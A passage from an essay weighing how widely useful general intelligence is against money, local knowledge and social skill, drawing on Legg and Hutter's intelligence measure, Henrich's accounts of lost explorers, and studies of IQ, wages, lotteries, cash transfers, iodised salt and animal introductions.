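If the fact helps in a single environment with a complexity of 100 bits, it adds at most 2^(−100), or about 8 × 10^(−31), even if it turns total failure there into complete success. The same reasoning applies to other non-negative weights, such as those allowed by the general definition in *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023), as long as total rewards lie between 0 and 1.

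An agent's score depends almost completely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) criticizes the formula for this bias towards simple environments. A quiz on the presidents' dates would be complex, because its program has to contain the answers. If the shortest program for the quiz is 300 bits long, the points an agent earns there by knowing all the dates add less than 10^(−90) to its overall score.

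The actual gain is often smaller than the bound, because an agent that learns well may soon discover the fact on its own. The fact can also lower the agent's score in environments where it is false. For example, an agent that types the same password into every machine will waste turns on the machines that don't accept it.

In *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter suggested giving worldly knowledge more credit by replacing K(μ) with K(μ|D), the length of the shortest program for μ when the machine already has some background knowledge D, such as Wikipedia. The program for the quiz then only has to point to the right article. If that takes 30 bits, the quiz has a weight of about a billionth, which is still small but far larger than before.

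The bound also depends on the reference machine. On a machine like Hibbard's, which gives half the weight to one chosen environment, a quiz on presidents could determine most of an agent's score. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) mentions choosing the universal machine with the fewest states as a possible safeguard.

Some facts hold in far more environments. In many simple ones, an action that has just been rewarded will probably be rewarded again, and some rewards depend on the agent's previous action. A fact that helps in a 10-bit environment can add as much as about 0.001 through that environment alone, roughly 10^27 times the limit for the 100-bit environment. Arithmetic and map-reading are similarly general in ordinary life, and an agent with enough knowledge of this kind is hard to distinguish from one that reasons well.

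### The explorers who starved among people who didn't

Local knowledge can still matter more than anything else in the place where it applies. In his lecture *The Secret of Our Success* (2016), which shares its title with his 2015 book, the evolutionary anthropologist Joseph Henrich discusses European explorers who got lost, including some who were neither stupid nor poorly equipped.

Sir John Franklin set out in 1845 to find the north-west passage. According to John Kay's review, *The Secret of Our Success* (2018), the expedition had food for years, a well-stocked library, fuel and desalinators. Ice trapped it in the Arctic. Franklin and, by CIFAR's count, 128 officers and crew died in conditions that native people had lived in for thousands of years.

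In 1860, Robert Burke and William Wills led the first European expedition across the interior of Australia. On the way back, they and their companion John King ran out of food at Cooper's Creek. According to the BBC's *How do people learn to cook a poisonous plant safely?*, both their camels were dead and they couldn't carry enough water to cross the desert to the nearest colonial outpost. Henrich notes that they couldn't fish or hunt. The local Yandruwandha people, who seemed to thrive there, gave them fish and cakes made from a fern called nardoo.

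The explorers then began gathering nardoo and making their own cakes. But nardoo contains thiaminase, an enzyme that causes vitamin B1 deficiency unless the cook processes the plant properly. *When Burke and Wills Ran Out of Food* (2021) describes how the men weakened as they ate the cakes, until Burke and Wills died. In his book, Henrich lists steps in the local method that probably weaken the enzyme, such as rinsing the flour with plenty of water and baking the cakes in ash.

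These steps would have been very hard to work out by reasoning. The cakes were filling, the deficiency developed slowly, and hunger and exhaustion could also explain the weakness. Chemists discovered the vitamin only about half a century later. The Yandruwandha didn't know about the enzyme either, but they had learned the method from one another.

The recipe might have saved two lives at Cooper's Creek, where money in a Melbourne bank was useless. In Melbourne the money was useful but the recipe was not, and the recipe would not have helped Franklin's men in the Arctic either. It is therefore useful in very few places, even though in one of them it could have been essential to survival.

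### Does culture explain more than intelligence?

Henrich draws a much broader conclusion, about why people can live in an immense variety of habitats with few genetic adaptations to particular ones. In an interview with the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, he mainly credits "our unique ability to learn from others" rather than "raw brainpower". On his account, a group's tools and techniques improve over many generations until they are better than anything one clever person could invent in a lifetime.

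Henrich also discusses an American party led by Isaac Strain that got lost in the Darién jungle in Panama in the 1850s. The men were well supplied, motivated and fairly cooperative, but couldn't master the basics of finding food. Henrich thinks that in a survival contest there, people would lose to small-brained monkeys that were also new to the area. This comparison is fairer in one way, since neither side has local knowledge. But monkeys can climb trees for food, so the result would depend on physical ability as well as intelligence.

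The explorers' deaths are weaker evidence about intelligence than about knowledge. Burke and the Yandruwandha all had human brains, so comparing them shows how much local knowledge helps people of roughly similar ability, but not how much ability itself helps. Measuring that would require comparing people with less intelligent animals that had the same chance to learn. Dogs that lived beside the creek, for example, never learned to make nardoo cakes. If people need intelligence to acquire culture, the two are complements.

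The cases also have other explanations. The BBC article attributes Burke and Wills's trouble to poor leadership, bad planning and misfortune. Franklin's expedition was large, and land that feeds small bands of hunters might not feed 129 people at once, whatever they know. Stories of lost explorers also leave out the explorers who coped.

Another reply is that culture is partly stored intelligence. If thousands of people each made one clever improvement to a hunting method, their descendants would benefit without having to be as clever. Patel gives the more recent example of Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine. Trevithick died in poverty, but Patel thinks that having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Comparing individuals would miss most of that gain. Henrich can answer that groups also keep useful methods that nobody understood, as with nardoo.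 Nobody knows how much of human culture came from insight and how much from luck and imitation.

Part of the disagreement is about what "intelligence" means. Learning from strangers in an unfamiliar desert is a way of choosing actions well in a situation nobody specified in advance, so it counts as general intelligence in the sense used here. Henrich's argument is therefore mainly against equating intelligence with solving puzzles on one's own. It doesn't settle whether the broad ability to learn helps in more places than money does.

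### Gains that cancel out

Kay attributes King's survival at Cooper's Creek to his success in making contact with the local people, an example of social skill working where money doesn't. But social skill, like money, depends on other people. In the four-environment example, it would help the traveller in the city and the village, the same two places where money helps. It wouldn't help her on the uninhabited island, where there is nobody to persuade, or in the exam, where she isn't allowed to talk. Legg and Hutter's simplest environments also contain nobody to persuade.

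Some of what social skill gains is also at other people's expense. Suppose the hotel has one room left and two travellers want it. The night porter chooses between them, and each traveller's chance is

own skill ÷ (own skill + rival's skill)

If both have a skill of 1, each has a chance of 1/2. If our traveller doubles her skill, her chance rises by 1/6 to 2/3, and her rival's falls to 1/3. If the rival then doubles his skill too, both are back at 1/2, so neither has gained anything, although each had a good reason to improve.

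Not all gains from social skill are like this. When the traveller gets the ticket clerk talking and he remembers his cousin's spare room, she gets a bed that would otherwise have stayed empty. Let *r* be the share of her gain that comes at rivals' expense. If her rivals improve as much as she does, and the losses they cause her cancel that share, then

gain when everyone improves = (1 − *r*) × gain when only she improves

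*r* is 1 for the last hotel room and 0 for the cousin's room. If her social skill gains her 0.2 on average and half of that comes from beating rivals, only 0.1 remains once everyone has the same skill.

Other assets also produce relative gains. If every stranded traveller hears that the guesthouse has one free room, the tip helps each of them much less, whereas the nardoo recipe works just as well when everyone knows it. Reasoning ability helps a student win a university place at another student's expense, but it can also help her repair a car. How broadly useful any asset is therefore depends on whether we consider its benefit to one person or to everyone.

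### Social skill and wages

In *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market* (2017), Deming measured how much employers pay for social skill. He used a survey that began in 1979 with a representative sample of Americans aged 14 to 22 and followed them until 2012. He measured cognitive skill by their scores on the Armed Forces Qualifying Test. For social skill, he combined how outgoing they said they were in 1981, how outgoing they said they had been at age six, how many clubs they joined in high school, and whether they played sports there.

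Deming found that people whose social skill was one standard deviation higher earned 10.7% more per hour. Among people with the same cognitive skill, the difference fell to 5.5%. People whose cognitive skill was one standard deviation higher earned 20.6% more. When he also accounted for education and other traits such as self-esteem, the differences fell to 2.9% for social skill and 12.6% for cognitive skill.

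Social skill and cognitive skill are complements, in the sense that social skill was worth more to people with more cognitive skill. In one of Deming's calculations, an extra standard deviation of social skill went with about 4.9% higher wages for someone of average cognitive skill, and about 6.8% for someone one standard deviation above average. Deming explains this by comparing workers with trading countries. Colleagues divide up tasks so that each does what they are relatively best at, and social skill makes this exchange easier. That helps more productive workers more, because they have more to trade.

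He then compared the first group with Americans who were 12 to 16 in 1997. To make the two surveys comparable, he looked only at ages 25 to 33 and used only questions about how outgoing people were. The table gives the difference associated with one standard deviation of each skill.

| | Cognitive skill | Social skill |
|---|---|---|
| Wages, earlier group | 20.3% | 2.0% |
| Wages, later group | 15.1% | 3.7% |
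| Chance of full-time work, earlier group | 6.8 points | 0.7 points |
| Chance of full-time work, later group | 7.6 points | 3.0 points |

The return to social skill rose while the wage return to cognitive skill fell, but in the later group cognitive skill was still worth about four times as much in wages as social skill. *The Growing Importance of Social Skills for Labor Market Outcomes* (Kim and Kwon, 2024) found that the rise in the return to social skill was largely confined to workers with a college education.

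Between 1980 and 2012, jobs that require a lot of social skill grew by 11.8 percentage points as a share of American employment, while jobs that require a lot of mathematics but little social skill shrank by 3.3 points. Deming attributed this partly to computers still being very poor at dealing with people, so the trend may not last if computers get better at it.

The measure of social skill is weak, because a shy person may understand others very well and an outgoing one may annoy them. Deming says that a poor measure may understate the importance of social skill. Wages are also a problem because they mix relative and absolute gains. To classify jobs, he used a government survey that lists coordination, negotiation, persuasion and social perceptiveness as social skills. Coordination and persuasion would both show up as higher pay, but coordination mostly adds to what a team can produce,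 while a persuasive applicant may just get a job that someone else would have done equally well.

### Some people make their teams better

An experiment with teams that don't compete avoids this problem. Weidmann and Deming (2021), in *Team Players*, first tested people individually on memorizing words, images and stories, on finding the maximum of an unknown function, and on solving visual puzzles like Raven's matrices. The participants then came to a laboratory at Harvard, where Weidmann and Deming randomly assigned each person to a team of three up to four times. The analysis covers 255 people and 343 teams.

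Weidmann and Deming predicted each team's result from its members' individual scores and calculated

team surplus = actual result − predicted result

A team's one good result could be due to any of its three members, or to luck. But if teams keep doing better than predicted whenever a certain person joins them, that person is probably the reason. Someone one standard deviation above average on this measure raised a team's result by about 0.13 standard deviations, roughly 65% of the effect of individual skill at the task.

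Such "team players" did not have noticeably higher IQs (the correlation was only 0.045), nor did they differ measurably in age, gender, education or personality. They did score higher on a test called Reading the Mind in the Eyes, in which people look at photographs of eyes and choose which of four words best describes the emotion. That correlation was 0.156, which is small but unlikely to be due to chance.

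To test whether the results carried over to a new task, Weidmann and Deming gave 85 of the teams a code to break. In their planned test, which used only the team-player scores, the effect was positive but could easily have been chance. They then combined those scores with the eyes test into one measure of social skill. A team whose average was one standard deviation higher on this measure did 0.214 standard deviations better, compared with 0.217 for average IQ. They conclude that social skill predicts team performance about as well as IQ. But with so few teams, either true effect could be close to zero or twice the estimate, and the two measures together explained only about 7% of the differences in performance between teams.

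Part of the effect may come from motivation. In the memory task, most teams gave each member different material to learn, yet people remembered more when their teammates scored higher on the eyes test. Teams with a good team player also rushed through the visual puzzles less often, in 5% of cases compared with 13%.

Unlike Deming's wage study, the experiment found no sign that social and cognitive skill are complements. Weidmann and Deming point out that their tasks were simple and left little to gain from dividing the work well. The teams had no rivals and earned no money for better results, so these gains did not come at anyone's expense.

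### Is social skill part of intelligence?

Social skill is only weakly correlated with tested ability. The correlation in Deming's data is 0.26, so one accounts for about 7% of the variation in the other. He cites other studies, many using proper tests of social and emotional intelligence, that found correlations with IQ between 0.25 and 0.35. Weidmann and Deming regard being a good team player as distinct from general ability.

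Whether social skill is a separate asset from intelligence depends on how intelligence is defined. General intelligence includes at least some social skill, because working out what a stranger wants is a new problem each time. Knowing which jokes a certain night porter likes is knowledge of a particular fact, and it doesn't help with the next porter.

If we count the general part of social skill as intelligence, then intelligence helps in more ways wherever there are people, which strengthens the case that it is more widely useful than money. But then we can't measure intelligence by IQ alone. The visual puzzles that Weidmann and Deming used did not measure whatever made some people good team players.

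### Trust, authority and cleverness

Patel thinks power comes mostly from authority and trust, which suggests that cleverness matters much less in dealing with people than in solving puzzles. He thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead us because their designers made them to reward strategic reasoning. In real life, he writes, "the physicists are not running the world." He suspects that extreme power is more closely related to height than to skill with abstract concepts, though he gives no figures.

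The most powerful people need not be the cleverest, even if cleverness helps. Suppose power and reasoning ability both follow a normal distribution and have a correlation of 0.3. People five standard deviations above average in power would then, on average, be only 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 standard deviations above average in reasoning. That is an IQ of about 122, which is high but far from the top. We can therefore learn little from rulers alone about how much reasoning would help an ordinary person gain influence. There are also very few ruling positions, so most of what someone gains by winning one is relative to other people.

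A commenter on Patel's essay replied that groups with more collective intelligence will generally succeed at the expense of others, even if power within each group goes to whoever is best at directing people. The commenter worried that an AI could combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's social sense, and run as thousands of cooperating copies. Patel thinks automated firms are more likely to outcompete everyone else through ordinary capitalism than a single AI is to outthink everyone.

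Authority, like money, is part of a person's state, while the social skill that wins it is largely part of her policy. A minister who loses an election is as clever and persuasive as she was before, but her former officials no longer carry out her orders.

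## What has been measured in people and animals

Researchers have tested the intelligence of thousands of children and teenagers and, ten or more years later, compared their scores with their education, jobs and incomes. They often also know how much the parents earned, which allows a rough comparison between being clever when young and growing up in a rich family.

### Clever children and rich parents

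*Intelligence and socioeconomic success* (Strenze, 2015) is a meta-analysis, or statistical summary, of such studies. It draws on 85 data sets, 49 of which include an intelligence test. The test had to come at least three years before success was measured. The correlations below are corrected for measurement error. "Parents' status" combines the parents' education, occupation and material well-being.

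| Correlation with | Education | Occupation | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Parents' status | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Parents' income | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.20 |

Strenze found that intelligence predicted people's education and occupation better than their parents' income did, and predicted their own income equally well. But the correlation between intelligence and income was 0.20, which accounts for only 4% of the variation in income (0.20² = 0.04). The correlation rose to 0.23 when Strenze included only samples of people who took an intelligence test before age 19 and reported their income after age 29.

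Strenze compared intelligence with parents' status in samples that had data on both. For occupation, 7 of 14 comparisons showed a significant difference, always in favour of intelligence. For income, 5 of 12 showed one, and only 2 of those favoured intelligence.

Parents' income is a poor measure of a person's own money. Rich parents may pass on connections, a good education and genes along with money, or they may pass on no money. People also report their parents' income inaccurately, so Strenze had to make a large correction, which adds uncertainty.

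He discusses three explanations for the link between test scores and success. High scorers may do better because they solve everyday problems better. A good home may raise both scores and success. Or schools and employers may select people by their scores, so that a high score helps them get admitted or hired even if the ability is of little use in their studies or work.

Strenze concludes that ability and family background both matter, because each still predicts success among people who are similar in the other. Comparing siblings is another way to account for family background, since they grow up with the same parents and mostly the same family income. *More than general intelligence* cites several such comparisons as evidence that intelligence itself raises people's social and economic position. There is little direct research on the effect of selecting people by test scores.

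### Thirty-five outcomes

Strenze also lists average correlations between intelligence and 35 outcomes, including school marks, leadership, happiness and road accidents. We can compute a rough version of the coverage measure by counting the correlations that exceed a threshold in a desirable direction.

| Threshold | Outcomes above it |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25 of 35 |
| 0.2 | 15 of 35 |
| 0.4 | 4 of 35 |

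Intelligence correlates most strongly with four outcomes: marks in primary school, educational attainment, supervisors' ratings of job performance, and occupational attainment. Its correlation with happiness is only 0.05, and with success in negotiations 0.07. A few of the correlations are unfavourable. People with anorexia tend to score higher on intelligence tests (0.20), and high scorers have slightly fewer children (−0.11), which is a disadvantage for anyone who wants a large family.

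The count depends on which outcomes psychologists chose to study. About half of the 35 concern school or work, where ability helps most, and none concerns how well people raise their children. Strenze gives no similar list for wealth, so these figures show how broadly ability helps but don't compare it with wealth.

He mentions Satoshi Kanazawa's theory, which might explain the pattern. Kanazawa thinks that people inherited specialized mechanisms for ancient tasks such as finding food and having children, and that general intelligence evolved for new ones. If so, intelligence should correlate with success at school but not with number of children. This would fit the idea of general intelligence as an ability to handle situations nobody specified in advance. But driving is as new as any school subject, and intelligence correlates only −0.12 with road accidents.

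### How well ability predicts job performance

The list gives a correlation of 0.53 between intelligence and supervisors' ratings of job performance, a figure from 1984 that is probably much too high. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021) traced the error to a standard statistical correction.

Employers see how well people perform only after hiring them. If an employer hires the half of the applicants with the best test scores, the scores of those hired will vary less, with a standard deviation only 0.60 times that of all applicants. This lowers the correlation between test scores and job performance and makes the test look less useful than it is. Researchers correct for this, in this case by multiplying the correlation by about 1 ÷ 0.60 = 1.67.

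But about 80% of the studies tested people who already had the job, and their employers had usually chosen them by other means, such as an interview. Even if interview results and test scores correlate at 0.5, the standard deviation of test scores among the people hired is at least 0.90 times that among applicants, unless the employer hires fewer than one applicant in ten. These studies therefore needed little or no correction, but earlier researchers had applied the large one to all of them.

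Without this mistake, the estimate for ability tests fell from 0.51, in an influential 1998 summary, to 0.31. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists a later estimate of 0.23, which would mean that ability accounts for about 5% of the differences in performance instead of 26%. Other psychologists object that the estimate may now be too low because most studies are left uncorrected, and that an average over all jobs hides a stronger effect in complex ones.

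Structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same planned questions, now have the highest estimate for predicting job performance, at 0.42, followed by tests of job knowledge at 0.40. Specific knowledge predicts performance better than general ability does. But a test of what plumbers know is useless for choosing nurses, and it can't identify which beginner would make the best plumber. An ability test can be used in all these cases, although it predicts less well in each.

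### Income without wealth

Zagorsky (2007), in *Do you have to be smart to be rich?*, studied 7,403 Americans who had taken a military aptitude test in 1980 and were around 40 by 2004. Each additional IQ point was associated with $234 to $616 more income a year, after he adjusted for other differences between people. But he found no statistically clear relationship between IQ and wealth (what people own minus what they owe).

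Financial trouble had no simple relationship with IQ either. According to Ohio State University's *You Don't Have To Be Smart To Be Rich, Study Finds* (2007), 7.7% of people with an IQ of 75 or less had maxed out a credit card. The share rose to 12.1% at an IQ of 90, fell to 5.4% at 115, and then rose again.

Zagorsky suspects that people with high scores save less, though he can't show this with his data. Someone who spends a higher income on travel may achieve more of her goals than someone who saves it, so her lack of savings doesn't prove that her ability was useless.

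His adjustments are another weakness. Scientific American's *A Wealth of Smarts Does Not Guarantee Actual Wealth* reports that he controlled for education and job status, among other things. Suppose reasoning well gets a woman into university and then into a good job, which lets her buy a house. Comparing her only with people who have the same education and job status leaves out most of what her ability did for her. The result also isn't independent of Deming's findings on wages and social skill, since both used the same survey and military test.

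### Scores at the top

Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, studied 59,000 Swedish men who had taken a compulsory test for military service. Cognitive ability and wages were strongly related overall, but above 60,000 euros a year average ability levelled off at the equivalent of an IQ of about 115. The best-paid 1% scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay. The data cover only cognitive skills and only men in Sweden, so the results may differ for women or in other countries (University of Amsterdam, 2023).

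Keuschnigg and his co-authors measured how able the rich are, not how much ability helps someone get rich. As with rulers, the first is weak evidence about the second, so their finding doesn't establish that ability stops helping at some point. Suppose that of 1,000 people, the 100 most able each have a 5% chance of reaching the top, and the other 900 each have a 1% chance. On average, 5 of the most able and 9 of the others will get there. Nearly two thirds of the people at the top are then outside the most able group, although being in that group made success five times as likely.

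Brown, Wai and Chabris, in *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, worked in the other direction, from ability in youth to later outcomes, using four studies with 48,558 participants in the United States and Britain. People with higher scores did better on most occupational, educational, health and social outcomes, and the study found no threshold beyond which higher scores stopped helping. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line explained only another 0.1% of the differences in outcomes on average. The straight line explained an average of between 0.2% and 25.6%, depending on the kind of outcome. Ability can therefore keep helping at high levels even if it helps little with a particular goal.

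Sala and Gobet argue in *Are rich people more intelligent?* that intelligence alone can't explain the gap between rich and poor, because intelligence follows a bell curve while wealth is concentrated in a few hands. This difference in shape is weak evidence, because a trait that follows a bell curve can produce a skewed distribution of wealth if its effects multiply. If every standard deviation of ability multiplied income by 1.5, someone three standard deviations above average would earn about eleven times as much as someone three below. That is still far too little to produce a billionaire, so Sala and Gobet are probably right that luck and inheritance account for much of the wealth at the very top.

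### Money that arrives by chance

Researchers can use lotteries to separate the effects of money from those of the abilities and family advantages that usually come with it. Among people with the same number of tickets in the same draw, winning depends only on chance.

Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2016), in *Wealth, Health, and Child Development*, used official records to follow Swedish lottery players. They found no evidence that winning made adults live longer or use less health care, though winners may have used slightly less mental health medication. They could rule out an effect on deaths over ten years even one sixth as large as the difference in death rates between richer and poorer Swedes would suggest. Effects on children's school performance and skills were mostly close to zero.

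Winning did affect life satisfaction and work. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) surveyed players 5 to 22 years after the draw and found that large prizes raised life satisfaction for more than a decade. The effect was small, about 0.04 standard deviations per $100,000, and the effects on happiness and mental health were smaller still. In another study of Swedish players, winners' annual earnings from work fell by roughly 1% of the prize. They presumably wanted the time off, so the drop is little evidence against the usefulness of money.

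Sweden already provides health care and schooling to people who can't pay for them, so more money may have had little left to improve. The participants were also all lottery players. Trials that give cash to poor people cover different circumstances.

In an American trial, 1,000 people with low incomes received 1,000 dollars a month for three years, while 2,000 others received 50 dollars a month. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt and colleagues, 2024) found that the larger payments led people to work and earn slightly less. Stress and food shortages fell considerably at first, but these improvements faded, and physical health didn't measurably change. In another trial, Baby's First Years, 1,000 low-income mothers received either 333 or 20 dollars a month, starting soon after they gave birth. When the children were four, the researchers found no clear difference between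 the two groups in language or the other main measures of development.

Cash had a far larger effect in rural Kenya. Over 10,500 poor households, in villages chosen at random, each received a single payment of about 1,000 dollars. *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?* (Walker and colleagues, 2025) found that 48% fewer infants died before their first birthday. Deaths fell most when the money arrived around the time of a birth and the family lived near a health facility with a doctor. This fits the condition that money helps only if the things its owner needs are for sale.

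### Ability that rises by chance

Researchers can't randomly assign intelligence, but the introduction of iodized salt came close to such an experiment. Too little iodine during pregnancy may cause lasting damage to the child's brain. In 1924, American companies began selling iodized salt across the country. People in areas with little natural iodine benefited most, and those born just before the change missed the benefit.

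Feyrer, Politi and Weil (2017), in *The Cognitive Effects of Micronutrient Deficiency*, compared US military recruits born before and after salt was iodized, in areas with more and less natural iodine. They didn't have the recruits' test scores, but the army sent men with higher scores to the air force more often, so they used these assignments to estimate iodine's effect on IQ. The estimated gain was about 15 points in the quarter of the population with the worst deficiency.

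Adhvaryu and colleagues (2020), in *When It Rains It Pours*, used the same change to study earnings. In states with high iodine deficiency, people exposed to iodised salt before birth later had incomes about 11% higher than expected, based on comparisons with slightly older people and with other states. They were also a little more likely to have a job. Young women accounted for most of the effect.

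We can't divide the 11% by the 15 points to get the value of an IQ point, because the two figures are for different groups. Iodine also affects energy and growth through the thyroid gland, so some of the extra income may have come from better physical health.

Schooling also raises test scores. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, combined studies of over 600,000 people, including some forced by new laws to stay in school longer, and found that each extra year added roughly one to five IQ points. Sala and Gobet write that such improvements come from training in specific skills and not from greater general ability. If so, the higher scores are partly a gain in knowledge, and we can't attribute all of education's effects on people's careers to general intelligence.

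The table summarizes what the lotteries, the cash trials and iodised salt changed.

| Outcome | More money | More ability (iodine) |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings from work | slightly lower in Sweden and the US | higher |
| Having a job or working longer | slightly less in the US | slightly more |
| Satisfaction with life | higher in Sweden | not measured |
| Adults' physical health | no clear change in Sweden or the US | not measured separately |
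| Infants' survival | much higher in Kenya | not measured |
| Children's skills | no clear change in Sweden or the US | not measured |

Money's effects are more varied than the first two rows suggest, but they depend heavily on place. The column for ability is mostly empty because the military and census records used in these studies contain little about happiness or family life, so the gaps are not evidence that ability is useless in those areas. The table also omits money's most reliable effect, which is that people can buy more with it, such as a larger flat. No trial is needed to show this.

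### Animals in new places

Nearly all of these studies cover different goals, but only in the country where each person lives. Animals that people have moved around the world provide evidence about many different environments.

Sol and colleagues (2005), in *Big Brains, Enhanced Cognition, and Response of Birds to Novel Environments*, collected over 600 cases in which people had released birds outside their native range. Species with large brains for their body size were more likely to establish themselves. They also tried new foods or new ways of feeding more often, which suggests that large brains helped by making behaviour more flexible.

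Sol and another group of colleagues (2008) found the same in more than 400 introductions of mammals. The pattern held after they controlled for the number of animals released and the number of habitat types each species used. The number released is the closest equivalent here to starting capital. Regardless of intelligence, a hundred pairs can survive a bad winter that would wipe out three pairs.

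Amiel, Tingley and Shine (2011) reported that large brains were also associated with success in unfamiliar places among reptiles and amphibians in six of the world's seven major regions, but not in Australasia. In fish, Drake (2007) found that success depended on the number of eggs and on parental care, not on brain size. So a larger brain seems to help in many unfamiliar places, but not for every kind of animal.

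These studies compare species, which differ in much more than brain size. People also didn't choose the species at random. They often released birds they wanted to hunt or listen to, in places where they expected the birds to survive. And brain size is a crude measure of intelligence even within one group of animals.

### What learning costs a fruit fly

If ability helps in so many places, one possible reason evolution hasn't made all animals clever is that being better at learning lowers an animal's fitness in other ways. Mery and Kawecki (2003) tested this in *A Fitness Cost of Learning Ability in Drosophila melanogaster*, using fruit flies they had bred for learning.

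Mery and Kawecki let each generation of flies lay eggs on orange or pineapple jelly, one of which contained bitter quinine. A few hours later, they let the flies choose again between the two fruits, this time without quinine. They bred the next generation from eggs on the fruit that had not been bitter, so flies that remembered which fruit to avoid had more descendants. After some 20 generations, the flies had become clearly better at learning.

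The researchers then made the larvae compete for food with larvae of another strain. When food was scarce, larvae from the learning lines survived less well than larvae from lines not bred for learning. There was nothing to learn in this contest, so the ability to learn lowered survival even when the larvae weren't using it.

Kotrschal and colleagues (2013) found a similar trade-off in guppies. Females bred for larger brains did better in a numerical test, but had smaller guts and fewer young.

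On the worst-case measure, a better brain can thus score below zero, because it makes its owner worse off in a place with little food and no useful patterns. One could object that these experiments measure the burden of a better brain and not its usefulness, and that money would look worse too if we subtracted the hours people work for it. The objection is fair for the traveller, who receives her improvement in reasoning as a gift, but a fly can't receive a better brain without the body that has to feed it. The experiments also tested only one kind of learning in one species, and children who reason well don't seem to have poorer health as a result. In the data that Brown, Wai and Chabris used, higher ability had practically no drawbacks.

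### A narrow range of people

Yudkowsky points out in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* that the market value of IQ reflects only differences between humans. The same limit applies to all the human studies, not just those of wages. Everyone in Strenze's samples could speak, plan for next week and learn to count, so the studies can't show how much these abilities help.

This is the problem that Sackett and his co-authors dealt with in job applicants, on a larger scale. The less people differ in ability, the lower its correlation with anything else. If *r* is the correlation in the narrow group, and ability has a standard deviation *u* times as large in a wider group, the correlation there is

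*r* × *u* ÷ √(1 − *r*² + *r*² × *u*²)

The correlation (*r*) between ability and income is about 0.20, so ability accounts for about 4% of the differences in income. In an imaginary population where ability varied five times as much, the correlation would be 1 ÷ √1.96, or about 0.71, and ability would account for about half of the differences.

The formula assumes that each additional step in ability adds as much outside the human range as within it, and that other influences on income stay the same. Nobody has measured whether either assumption holds. Wealth would also show higher correlations in a survey with a much wider range of fortunes, since hardly anyone in these surveys owns a billion dollars. A low correlation for ability or wealth reflects how much ordinary differences between people matter, and is very little evidence of what an extreme amount would do.

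The range of societies is also narrow. Strenze included only Western countries, and 36 of his 49 data sets with intelligence tests come from the United States. Money is useful in these countries because people can buy most of what they need, and ability is useful because schools and employers reward the skills that the tests measure. Henrich's lost explorers were in places where neither condition held, and no one has collected test scores and earnings there.

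The studies also don't establish how much ability a given amount of money can buy, which again varies from place to place. Adding iodine to salt costs a few cents per person a year. It may raise a child's IQ by more than any tutor could where mothers lack iodine, but it adds nothing where they already get enough.
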